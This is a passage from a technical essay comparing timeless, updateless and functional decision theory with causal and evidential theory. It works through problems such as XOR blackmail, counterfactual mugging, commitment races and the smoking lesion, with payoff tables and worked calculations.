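| Supposing, then conditioning | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | Pays |
| Inferring causes, then supposing | −500,500 | −500,000 | Refuses |

An agent that holds the observation fixed treats the letter's arrival and the probability of termites as unaffected by its choice, so paying only costs it another 1,000 dollars.

An agent that supposes an action and then conditions on the letter gets the same figures as EDT. The letter is sent only if the agent is forecast to pay or the house has termites, but not both. When the agent supposes that it pays, this settles the forecast, and it concludes from the letter that there are no termites. When it supposes that it refuses, it concludes that there are termites, although the forecast and the state of the house don't affect each other.

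This agent pays more reliably than an EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent stops paying if it gives paying a probability of zero. An agent that sets its output by intervention can still consider paying in that case, and it pays regardless of how likely it thought it was to do so. With even odds of termites, it pays if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

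An agent that infers causes first treats the termites as a background fact, so its estimate of the chance of termites stays the same whichever output it supposes. But it does recompute whether the letter would have been sent. If it were an agent that pays and it had termites, no letter would have come and it would have had nothing to pay, so paying costs 500 dollars on average instead of 1,000.

What the agent expected of itself matters less here than in the hitchhiker problem. If it began with a probability *q* of paying, refusing is better by

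$$1{,}000 \times \frac{(1-t)\,q}{(1-t)\,q + t\,(1-q)}$$

dollars, where the fraction is the probability, given the letter, that the agent is a payer. This is never negative, so no expectation can lead the agent to prefer paying. If it was certain that it would refuse, the difference is zero. The letter then proves that there are termites, and the agent reasons that a payer would have lost the same million without ever receiving a letter.

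### Refusing one blackmailer and paying another

The procedures also differ, in another way, on mechanical blackmail, a second problem from the FDT paper. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent 1,000,000 dollars each. Once the program is running, nothing can stop it unless the agent pays 1,000 dollars. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT and EDT agents pay to avoid the larger loss, while an FDT agent refuses because a refuser never gets blackmailed. An FDT agent would refuse even if she mistakenly targeted 0.09 per cent of refusers, since refusing would then cost only 900 dollars on average.

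The table below adds the updateful procedures, for an agent with no strong expectation about its own choice:

| Procedure | Parfit's hitchhiker | XOR blackmail | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the observation fixed | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Supposing, then conditioning | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Inferring causes, then supposing | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

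On these three problems, holding the observation fixed gives the same verdicts as CDT, supposing and then conditioning matches EDT, and inferring causes matches the updateless theories. In the closed-box version of Newcomb's problem, however, all three procedures take one box, while CDT takes both.

### Which procedure does each theory use?

TDT and updateful FDT appear to disagree when we take TDT's verdicts from reports and derive updateful FDT's from its notation. According to LessWrong's wiki article on Yudkowsky's theory, a timeless agent pays the driver. To do so, it must infer causes before intervening, and an agent that does that refuses the XOR blackmailer. If we build updateful FDT by writing "OBS = letter" into the printed formula, and read the result in Pearl's usual way, the agent intervenes first and conditions afterwards. It then refuses to pay the driver and pays the blackmailer,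 the reverse of TDT's reported verdicts on both problems. But the rewritten TDT formula has the same form and, read the same way, gives the same two verdicts as updateful FDT.

The FDT papers' discussion of the letter narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when their agent supposes it answers differently, the probability that it sees the letter changes, but the probability of termites doesn't. This rules out keeping the letter fixed. It also suggests that we shouldn't take the "OBS = full" in their formula for transparent Newcomb literally, because the same notation applied to the letter would make their agent pay.

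The calculation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* also includes cases in which no letter arrives, but it doesn't specify whether the agent has already updated its probability of termites on the letter. If the agent hasn't, the calculation is updateless; otherwise, the agent is inferring causes and then supposing. The agent refuses either way, so we can't tell from the example which was intended.

*Operationalizing FDT* gives a more definite rule. Its preferred operator makes the agent forget facts that depend on its decision, so in XOR blackmail the agent forgets the letter and refuses to pay. The post itself discusses a logical version, in which you prove early in life that you will either die soon or burn 10 dollars, but not both. Burning the money doesn't affect whether you die. If you remember the proof while you suppose that you burn the money, you conclude that you will live, so you burn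 it. If you forget the proof because the truth of its conclusion depends on what you do, you keep the money. The post suggests that there is more than one way to resolve the case.

### When the verdicts must match

Timeless and updateful functional decision theory can't disagree when both choose between acts and are given the same procedure, the same probabilities and the same graph of what depends on what. Their calculations then differ only in the name of the node on which the agent intervenes.

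Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateful functional decision theory (FDT) can differ if updateful FDT chooses policies, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. It can then coordinate copies of the agent that see different things, which TDT fails to do. Choosing policies makes no difference in XOR blackmail, because the agent has a choice to make only if the letter arrives.

The two theories could also disagree because of the graph. In the published FDT formula, the node includes the agent's exact probabilities and its graph, so two agents with slightly different beliefs have different nodes, and someone has to specify how closely those nodes vary together. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT lacks the theory of similarity between algorithms that it needs. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that two realistic agents cooperate reliably if they condition on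 logical facts, but not if they intervene on them. A timeless agent that conditioned could therefore cooperate where a functional agent that intervened would defect. But the choice between conditioning and intervening is open in both theories.

Writers disagree about how the theories are related. A version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, quoted by a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. Another participant thought FDT was basically a reformulation of UDT, and said that FDT differs from TDT because TDT updates on the current situation.

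*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) instead states that FDT updates and UDT doesn't, and concludes that an agent expecting to play certain games would convert to UDT. According to a later correction, this applies only to the formulation in the paper and may not hold for the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. But the formulation in the paper is already updateless, and differs from the preferred version only in that it doesn't choose between policies.

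### Two changes at once

Much of this confusion comes from how the FDT paper compares FDT with CDT. FDT intervenes on the decision procedure instead of the act, and it also stops conditioning on observations, so when it does better than CDT, either change could be the reason. TDT makes only the first change, so comparing it with CDT isolates the effect of logical counterfactuals, as long as the agent holds its observation fixed.

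For the other half of the comparison, we need a theory that doesn't update but relies on physical causation, such as Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett argues that predictors and simulations can matter to the decision only if the agent refuses to condition on some observations, and counts this refusal as an advantage when the agent has to give reliable assurances.

The thesis discusses what a policy is and when it exists, and the timing is important. If the policy is already in place when a predictor studies the agent, it can be an ordinary cause of her forecast. An agent that chooses as if it were setting that earlier policy doesn't need logical counterfactuals. The third column below works out the verdicts of a simple theory along these lines, and may not match Barnett's in every detail:

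| Problem | CDT | TDT, holding the observation fixed | Earlier policy, physical causation, no updating | FDT as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, closed box | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin of separate origin | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
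| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In the closed-box problem and the prisoner's dilemma, the agent has nothing relevant to update on, so FDT's gain over CDT doesn't come from being updateless. In transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, logical counterfactuals don't help an agent that holds its observation fixed, and choosing a policy in advance is enough without them. Logical counterfactuals are required only when the agent faces a twin with a separate origin, because if two agents on opposite sides of the universe arrived at the same decision procedure independently, neither one's policy causes the other's.

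XOR blackmail adds nothing to the case against CDT, because CDT also refuses to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares use the problem against EDT, but FDT differs from EDT in two ways. It intervenes instead of conditioning on the act, and it doesn't update on the letter. Either difference can be enough to make an agent refuse. CDT updates on the letter but refuses because it intervenes on the act. Wei Dai's UDT conditions on statements about its own output, much as EDT conditions on acts, but it refuses because it doesn't update on the letter.

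Some critics question whether the theories' winnings can be compared at all. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes a complaint that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". On this view, moving the intervention to the decision procedure changes what counts as the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent treats its twin as a second instance of itself, while a CDT agent treats the twin as someone else, so they aren't solving quite the same problem. Critics add that a theory could count everyone with the same genes as one agent and claim the same success with identical twins. Defenders answer that such a theory would be wrong whenever the twins chose differently, so we can at least check whether two agents decide alike.

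## Would a timeless agent rewrite itself to be updateless?

A timeless agent would rewrite itself if it expected to face counterfactual mugging and hadn't yet seen how the coin landed. Its successor would resemble an updateless agent, but would still condition on everything the agent had learned before the change. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, given the chance, it would not replace its own way of deciding. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on timeless decision theory (TDT) uses reflective consistency as a test to argue against causal and evidential decision theory, but TDT fails it in counterfactual mugging.

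### The test against causal and evidential theory

Suppose a causal agent expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow and can edit its own program today. If it leaves the program alone, the predictor will foresee that it takes both boxes, and the agent will get $1,000. If it adds an instruction to take only the closed box, the edit will cause the predictor to put $1 million there. CDT therefore recommends the edit. But if the agent first considers the problem after the boxes are filled, an edit can't change their contents, so it takes both.

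For EDT, Yudkowsky invents a problem called Newcomb's Soda. An experimenter gives each participant one of two sodas at random. The first creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second creates one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda later receives 1,000,000 dollars, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives 1,000 dollars. In the past, 90 per cent of those who ate chocolate had drunk the first soda, and 90 per cent of those who ate vanilla had drunk the second.

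When an evidential agent chooses its ice cream, it values chocolate at 900,000 dollars and vanilla at 101,000, so it eats chocolate. But a commitment made before it drinks the soda is no evidence about which soda it will get. Committing to chocolate is then worth 500,000 dollars and committing to vanilla 501,000, so the agent would rather commit to vanilla.

Failing the test is not always a fault. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box problem, a superintelligence threatens to kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses a box by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Any agent that loved its daughter would rewrite itself, whatever its decision theory. Yudkowsky therefore applies the test only to *decision-determined* problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent chooses, not how it chooses. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor rewards anyone who will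 take one box, whatever their reason.

Some causal theorists accept that the agent would make the edit but deny that this counts against CDT. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who imagines Rachel taking the extra $1,000. Rachel admits that she would be richer if she were the sort of person who refuses it. According to Joyce, she wishes she had that person's options but does not endorse that person's choice. Barnett similarly separates the question of which theory we should program into an AI from the question of which theory describes ideal rationality.

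### A timeless agent before and after the toss

LessWrong's wiki article on UDT reports the same pattern for CDT and EDT in counterfactual mugging. Agents using either theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, but would see the value of agreeing beforehand to pay. The extension to TDT below is derived from TDT's formula.

A TDT agent that learns about the game before Omega tosses the coin thinks heads and tails are equally likely, but it can foresee that it will update on tails and refuse to pay. The game is therefore worth nothing to it. Binding itself to pay on tails would make the game worth 4,950 dollars, so it would pay any fee below that amount to do so. An agent that first hears of the game after the coin lands tails values the same commitment at −100 dollars and wouldn't accept it for free. An updateless agent pays Omega on tails without having to buy a commitment first.

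All three updateful procedures give this result, because the coin doesn't depend on the agent's output. In transparent Newcomb, the incentive to change depends on the procedure. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that holds its observation fixed expects 11,000 dollars, and would pay up to about 979,000 dollars beforehand to become an agent that follows the best policy. An agent that infers causes before supposing an output usually takes one box already, so it has much less to gain.

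It is less clear whether this failure counts against TDT by Yudkowsky's own standards. He treats willingness to pay for a commitment as a sign of dynamic inconsistency if deciding early and deciding on the spot lead to the same outcome. This condition holds in counterfactual mugging, because Omega treats an agent that committed in advance the same as one that would decide to pay when asked. TDT is therefore dynamically inconsistent by this standard.

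Yudkowsky's definition of a decision-determined problem lets the outcome depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces. Counterfactual mugging falls outside this definition because, when the coin lands heads, Omega's reward depends on a decision the agent never faces. Parfit's hitchhiker also falls outside it, since an agent left in the desert never gets to choose whether to pay. Yet *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the hitchhiker among the problems that Yudkowsky's approach answers in a reflectively consistent way.

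Commenters on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* also disagreed about the word "inconsistent". One pointed out that an agent can refuse Omega and still be dynamically consistent in the standard sense, if it predicts its own refusal and never plans to pay. Philosophers call this *sophisticated choice*. Wei Dai replied that such an agent would still rewrite itself before hearing how the coin landed, and called the property it lacks "self-endorsement". The commenter compared this to the academic term *self-recommendation*, which describes a theory that permits its own use when applied to the choice of which theory to use.

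Soto instead calls a theory *dynamically stable* if an agent following it acts the same whether or not it can commit to a policy. A timeless agent that foresees its own refusal is dynamically consistent in the commenter's sense but unstable in Soto's.

### What would the agent turn into?

Suppose that rewriting is free, the agent can write any program it likes, and outcomes depend only on what the program does. TDT selects acts, but here the act is writing a program, which determines a response to every later observation. A single act therefore selects a whole policy. The following formula is derived from the TDT formula on these assumptions:

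$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; E\,[\,V \mid \mathrm{OBS}=x_0,\ \mathrm{true}(\text{successor}=\pi)\,]$$

Here *x*₀ is everything the agent has observed by the time it rewrites itself. When the successor later sees *x*, it does π\*(*x*). The successor is in effect a UDT1.1 agent whose prior is whatever the timeless agent believed at the time of the rewrite. It can also solve coordination problems that TDT can't. If the agent expects Omega to copy it and number the copies, it can first program its successor to choose A if numbered 1 and B if numbered 2.

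The successor doesn't condition on later observations when it ranks policies, but it keeps *x*₀ fixed. If *x*₀ includes the fact that a coin landed tails, every policy that pays on that coin loses 100 dollars, so the successor refuses to pay. It also refuses when the "coin" is a digit of pi that the agent computed before the change.

For example, suppose that Omega tosses one coin a day for ten days and announces each result immediately. Afterwards, she asks for 100 dollars for each tails, and gives 10,000 dollars for each heads if she predicts that the agent would have paid for that coin had it landed tails. A timeless agent treats each coin as a separate decision and can first rewrite itself after the fourth toss. Its successor will pay for tails on the last six days but not on the first four. Before the first toss, the expected value of this behavior is 6 × 4,950, or 29,700 dollars. An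 updateless agent that started with no knowledge of the coins would expect 49,500 dollars, and a timeless agent that never changed would expect nothing.

The successor never wants to correct this, because it inherited the belief that the first four results are settled and so expects that paying for any of them would only lose money.

### When is it too late for a causal agent?

A causal agent also has a reason to rewrite itself before a mugging, but that reason can disappear earlier. Suppose Omega forecasts on Monday what the agent will do if the coin lands tails, the agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday, and Omega tosses the coin on Wednesday.

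On Tuesday, a timeless agent supposes that its computation returns "become a payer". Monday's forecast depends on that computation, so the agent supposes that the forecast was different too, and values the change at 4,950 dollars. A causal agent treats the forecast as settled, so it expects becoming a payer to gain it nothing on heads and cost it 100 dollars on tails. That is an average loss of 50 dollars, so it doesn't change.

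| When the agent can rewrite itself | Successor of TDT | Successor of CDT | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast and the toss | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After the forecast, before the toss | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| After the toss, before the forecast and before learning the result | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After seeing tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The updateless agent in the last column has a prior that doesn't include the result of the toss. For the timeless agent, only what it has learned matters, while a causal agent must also act before the predictor makes her forecast. These verdicts on the mugging are derived, but Yudkowsky describes the causal agent's cut-off in Newcomb's problem. He imagines an agent called Gloria who always makes the choice with the best outcome in a decision-determined problem. A causal agent that can commit itself does as well as Gloria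 if it hears about the problem early enough, but Gloria does better if the agents learn which problem they face only after the predictor has moved.

### Why the date of the change matters

Suppose two timeless agents have the same values and evidence, and on Friday both know the coin landed tails. One rewrote itself on Monday, before the toss, while the other rewrites itself on Friday. The first agent pays and the second refuses.

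UDT evaluates policies with a prior that stays the same as the agent learns, so a UDT agent's decision doesn't depend on when it first thought of rewriting itself. This doesn't remove the cut-off entirely, because a UDT agent whose prior already included tails would also refuse.

A timeless agent should, by its own beliefs, rewrite itself to be updateless as soon as it can. Any policy it might adopt tomorrow in response to new information can go into today's program as a conditional instruction. Waiting therefore can't improve the expected result, and the agent might see how another coin lands before it rewrites itself. This argument assumes that the agent's present beliefs cover everything it might learn and are good enough to plan with.

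### Do the updateless theories pass?

UDT1.1 passes the test if the problem is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour, not on whether the agent modifies itself to produce it. Demski and colleagues make this assumption in their work on "tiling", their term for agents keeping their properties over time. Counterfactual mugging is fair in this sense, although it isn't decision-determined under Yudkowsky's definition.

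For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. Fairness makes the two equally valuable, which proves that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. UDT1.1 has already chosen every future act in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't predict.

A UDT1.0 agent can have a reason to modify itself towards UDT1.1. In one example, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets 10 dollars if it chooses green both times, 5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. A UDT1.0 agent that treats the other choice as independent will press red if it thinks the chance that the other choice is green is below one third. It can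 therefore end up with 5 dollars when it could have had 10.

Demski and colleagues can prove that UDT1.0 never strictly prefers self-modification if they assume such failures away, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". In another proof, the agent can be uncertain about its later acts as long as it knows they will follow the UDT1.0 rule. This proof covers only self-modifications that change one response, and the agent must know in advance how good its best later act will be. They compare that knowledge to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

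### Guards and inmates

The printed FDT formula also selects acts, and *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) gives a problem in which an agent would rather not follow it. Someone clones a deterministic agent and makes the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, with one as the "guard" and the other as the "inmate". Each learns its own role, and the guard gets one unit more than the inmate would in the same position. These illustrative payoffs fit that description:

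| Guard | Inmate | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

An agent that follows the printed formula intervenes only on its response to the role it sees. According to the post, neither copy's response depends on the other's, so each gains one unit by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and average 1.5 units. Before learning its role, the agent would prefer a policy of cooperating in either role, which averages 2.5 units.

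Intervening on one response can't affect the other copy, even if both responses depend on some shared computation, an objection the post considers. The intervention cuts the arrow that leads into the response, so the supposed change never reaches the shared computation.

As a commenter pointed out, the policy version of FDT avoids the failure, and the same change fixes the simpler version of UDT.

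An agent that selects acts rather than policies fails even if it doesn't update. One that selects policies still fails if it updates and each copy cares only about itself. With the payoffs above, the guard would then prefer the policy in the third row and the inmate would prefer the one in the second, so both would defect. An agent that selects policies without updating picks the first row and has no reason to rewrite itself.

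### What do updateless agents give up?

Soto thinks complete updatelessness is probably the only way to make a theory dynamically stable, but he considers it a bad idea. In his replies to comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with each other.

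His main example is chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. An agent that waits to see what its opponent does will swerve if the opponent is committed to going straight. An opponent that knows this has a reason to commit first. Each agent may therefore want to commit before it learns much about the other. Soto and others call this a *commitment race*.

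Suppose that winning is worth 10 dollars, swerving alone is worth nothing and a crash costs each driver 90 dollars. An agent that expects to have to swerve if it waits will commit to going straight when it thinks the opponent is more than 90 per cent likely to give way. If two updateless agents begin with that belief, they both commit and crash, even though each has followed the best policy according to its prior. A timeless agent that rewrote itself while holding the same belief would give its successor the same policy.

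One commenter doubted that updateless agents would get into such races, because they could first try to agree on a fair plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the opponent had already committed to going straight, the agent could go straight just often enough to make the opponent regret not cooperating. With the payoffs above, the fair plan is worth 5 dollars to each driver. If the agent goes straight more than 5 per cent of the time, the bully's expected winnings fall below that, but at 5 per cent the agent loses 4.50 dollars on average. Soto replied that the opponent might have its own idea of fairness and punish agents that don't share it. Here too, whether the threat works depends on the agents' priors.

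Another commenter asked how there could be a race, since each agent's program already determines its decision and the agent's calculation only reveals it. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result beforehand, so one can still commit after less thought than the other. He calls this settling its policy first in "logical time".

Yudkowsky, as Soto understands him, expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid these failures. Soto replies that greater intelligence helps with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not with beating a copy of yourself. Better reasoning would give agents new ways both to cooperate and to exploit each other.

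Another commenter thought the difficulty came from game theory rather than updatelessness, because problems with several agents can't in general be reduced to problems with one. Soto agreed that the obstacle may be unavoidable in principle, but thought practical solutions might still work well for the priors real agents are likely to have.

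## Which problems do all the variants answer alike?

TDT and every version of UDT and FDT agree on four of the best-known problems in decision theory. Agents that follow these theories take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, cooperate with a twin who has seen the same things, smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and stay put in Death in Damascus. In these problems, the agent sees nothing beforehand that depends on its choice, so updating doesn't change the verdict. Any copies see the same thing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing one act.

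### Newcomb's problem with a closed box

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the two outputs are worth

$$\text{closed box only: } 0.99(1{,}000{,}000) + 0.01(0) = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01(1{,}001{,}000) + 0.99(1{,}000) = 11{,}000$$

dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares give these figures for FDT. A LessWrong post from 2012, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, reports that agents following TDT or UDT also take one box.

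The agent sees the same closed box whatever the predictor has forecast. Conditioning on seeing it rules out no worlds, so a timeless agent does the same calculation as an updateless one, whichever of the three ways it updates. Every variant takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

An EDT agent gets the same two figures, so it takes one box too. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability *p* to the box being full. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

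### Twins who see the same thing

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its psychological twin choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* specifies that the twins have the same state of knowledge, which makes the variants agree. The same program runs twice on the same input, so one output determines both choices. A timeless agent that conditions on what it has seen still believes that its twin has seen the same thing. An agent that chooses a policy only has to pick one action for the input that both twins receive. Every variant therefore compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates. The variants may disagree if the twins learn different things, such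 as which of them is the guard.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) works through the prisoner's dilemma against a twin for an updateless agent, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) shows that a timeless agent cooperates if it knows that its opponent also follows TDT. EDT agents cooperate too, because cooperating is good evidence that the twin will do the same. CDT agents defect, because defecting gains them $1,000 whatever the twin does.

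### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99 per cent chance of fatal cancer, while everyone else has a 1 per cent chance. Smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 dollars to an agent with the lesion, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000 dollars.

An EDT agent treats smoking as evidence of the lesion. If the act reveals the lesion perfectly, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking is worth $11,000, the same values as the two options in Newcomb's problem, so the agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes because smoking can't give it cancer.

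An FDT agent also smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent doesn't know whether it has the preferences of someone with the lesion. Supposing that the decision procedure with those preferences returns "smoke" doesn't change the agent's chance of having the lesion. If that chance is *p*, the supposition adds 1,000*p* dollars to the agent's expected utility, because the procedure controls the agent's act only if the agent has the lesion.

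The other variants' verdicts follow from their formulas if neither the lesion nor the cancer depends on the agent's computation. Wei Dai's version of UDT is less straightforward because it conditions on statements about what a program returns. Learning what a particular program returns is no evidence about who has the lesion. But if the agent conditioned on what "my program" returns without knowing which program it was running, the output could be evidence of the lesion, and the agent might refrain from smoking, as an EDT agent does.

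The variants would still agree if the agent noticed a craving that only people with the lesion have. A timeless agent would condition on the craving and value smoking at an extra 1,000 dollars. An updateless agent would value it at an extra 1,000*p* dollars, where *p* is the prior probability of the craving, because it would also count the worlds without a craving. Both would smoke, since the choice affects neither the chance of the craving nor what happens without it. EDT agents would smoke too, because once they notice the craving, they learn nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Philosophers call this argument the "tickle defence" of EDT.

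Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deters the agent from smoking would disappear. Altair replaces the lesion with toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that he supposes makes people fonder of cats. If fondness for cats is worth 1,000 dollars and the illness costs 1,000,000, an EDT agent avoids becoming fond of cats whenever fondness raises the probability of illness by more than a tenth of a percentage point. CDT agents ignore this correlation, and so do all the variants if the infection doesn't depend on their computation.

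### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, Death tells an agent that he is coming for it tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will look, and he predicts people perfectly. The agent can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and it values survival at $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent recognises that Death will be wherever it goes. Staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so it stays. The TDT and UDT formulas give the same values, because Death's choice of city depends on the agent's computation. Death gives the same warning whether the agent will stay or flee, so the warning doesn't separate the variants. If he also named the city, the warning would depend on the agent's output, and this argument that the variants agree would no longer work.

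EDT agents stay as well, but CDT agents have trouble settling on an answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses smaller sums, with life worth 1,000 dollars and the journey costing 1. A CDT agent that is 90 per cent sure it will stay values staying at 100 dollars and fleeing at 899, so it wants to flee. But once it expects to flee, staying looks better. On James Joyce's account, the agent revises its expectations until the options look equally good, which happens when it is 50.05 per cent sure of staying, but Death still finds it whichever city it chooses.

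Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the CDT agent a truly random coin for 1 dollar. Death can't predict the coin, so using it to choose a city gives a 50 per cent chance of survival. The CDT agent declines because it calculates that its own choice already gives it at least that chance. With the original sums, using the coin is worth 499,499 dollars after subtracting the average cost of travel and the price of the coin, so all the variants would buy it.

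### What these problems test

| Problem | EDT | CDT | All the variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, closed box | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Twins who see the same thing | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Smoking lesion | Refrains | Smokes | Smokes |
| Death in Damascus | Stays | No stable choice | Stays |

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" if the agent's act provides evidence about the world beyond what the act causes. All four problems fit this description. EDT uses all of this evidence and CDT uses none of it. The variants use it only if it concerns something that depends on the agent's computation, such as a forecast. A lesion doesn't depend on that computation, so the variants ignore the evidence that smoking provides about it.

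Yudkowsky and Soares describe an argument that even a causal agent treats the two cases differently. It would commit in advance to taking one box, but it would not commit to refusing cigarettes, because that commitment would not improve its health.

These four problems therefore test the variants as a group against the two older theories and give no reason to prefer an updateless theory to an updateful one.

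### Five dollars or ten

Some problems cause the same difficulty for every variant. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own program chooses between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill by looking for proofs of what it would get by taking each one. Suppose it first finds a proof that taking the 5 would give it 5 dollars and that taking the 10 would give it nothing. This proof leads it to take the 5, which makes the statement "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false.

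Soares and Fallenstein give a related example. An algorithm evaluates a program that always chooses Low, which gives 1, although Medium would give 2 and High would give 3. Since the algorithm can prove that the program doesn't choose Medium, it can also prove that choosing Medium would give 3. If it considers Medium before High, it wrongly reports Medium as the best choice.

Their algorithm avoids the mistake when it evaluates itself. It starts with the best outcome and performs any act that it can prove leads there. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some act, it could also prove that this act led to the best outcome. It would then have to take that act, contradicting the proof, or take another act that also provably led to the best outcome. But the algorithm needs a device that can determine whether a proof exists, however long the search, and it isn't designed for random outcomes.

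Updating doesn't help, because the agent sees the same two bills whatever it chooses. Choosing policies doesn't help either, because the agent might also prove that it won't follow a policy and draw false conclusions about what that policy would achieve. The printed FDT formula avoids the problem only because it relies on a supplied graph in which taking the $10 bill yields $10.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its choice isn't always enough. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent chooses between 1 dollar and 100 dollars. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses the choice, and the agent then needs a medical check that costs 1,000 dollars. An EDT agent that expects to take 1 dollar treats taking 100 dollars as evidence of a cosmic ray, so it values that choice at about −900 dollars and takes 1 dollar. An FDT agent calculates the same chance of a ray whichever output it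 supposes, so it takes 100 dollars.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Suppose that in the closed-box problem, the predictor has a small computer and the agent has a large one. Before choosing, the agent runs the predictor's program and learns what she forecast. If it treats the result as settled, it takes both boxes, because that gains it an extra 1,000 dollars whatever she forecast. The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but she can follow this short argument, so she forecasts "both" and leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets 1,000 dollars, although it could have had 1,000,000 if it hadn't used its extra computing power this way.

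The situation resembles transparent Newcomb, except that the agent calculates the forecast instead of seeing it. As with the digit of pi, ignoring observations isn't enough. An updateless agent that uses everything it can prove takes both boxes, as does a timeless agent that treats the calculated forecast as settled. Either might do better by choosing from an earlier state, when it understood that the forecast depends on its policy but hadn't yet calculated the forecast.

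*A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* also asks whether someone who reads a result from an automatic theorem prover has learned it by reasoning or by observation. An agent could run the predictor's program on a separate machine and read the forecast from the screen. A rule that ignores observations but accepts calculations would need a way to decide whether the agent had observed the forecast or calculated it.

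An agent can run into trouble by being cleverer than the predictor. Soares and Fallenstein warn of another problem, which is that their algorithm may find no useful proof if other agents are themselves searching for proofs about what it will do.

### An opponent who is only similar

Suppose next that the agent's opponent in a prisoner's dilemma makes the same choice as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein use this example to show that an agent needs to recognise more than exact copies of itself. With their payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, the options are worth

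$$\text{cooperate: } 0.8(2) + 0.2(0) = 1.6 \qquad\quad \text{defect: } 0.8(1) + 0.2(3) = 1.4$$

so every variant cooperates. If the choices matched less than 75 per cent of the time, every variant would defect. With Yudkowsky and Soares's larger payoffs, the threshold is only 50.05 per cent.

The arithmetic is easy once we know how often the choices match, but none of the theories explains how to find that out. The opponent's program might use another programming language or be deliberately hard to read. It might also reach similar decisions without referring to the agent. The match must hold even when the agent supposes a different output, so a record of past agreement may not be enough.

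Altair considers an opponent who might follow TDT or might reason in some unrelated way. Let *t* be the probability that the opponent follows TDT and makes the same choice as the agent. With the smaller payoffs, cooperating is better by

$$t - (1-t) = 2t - 1$$

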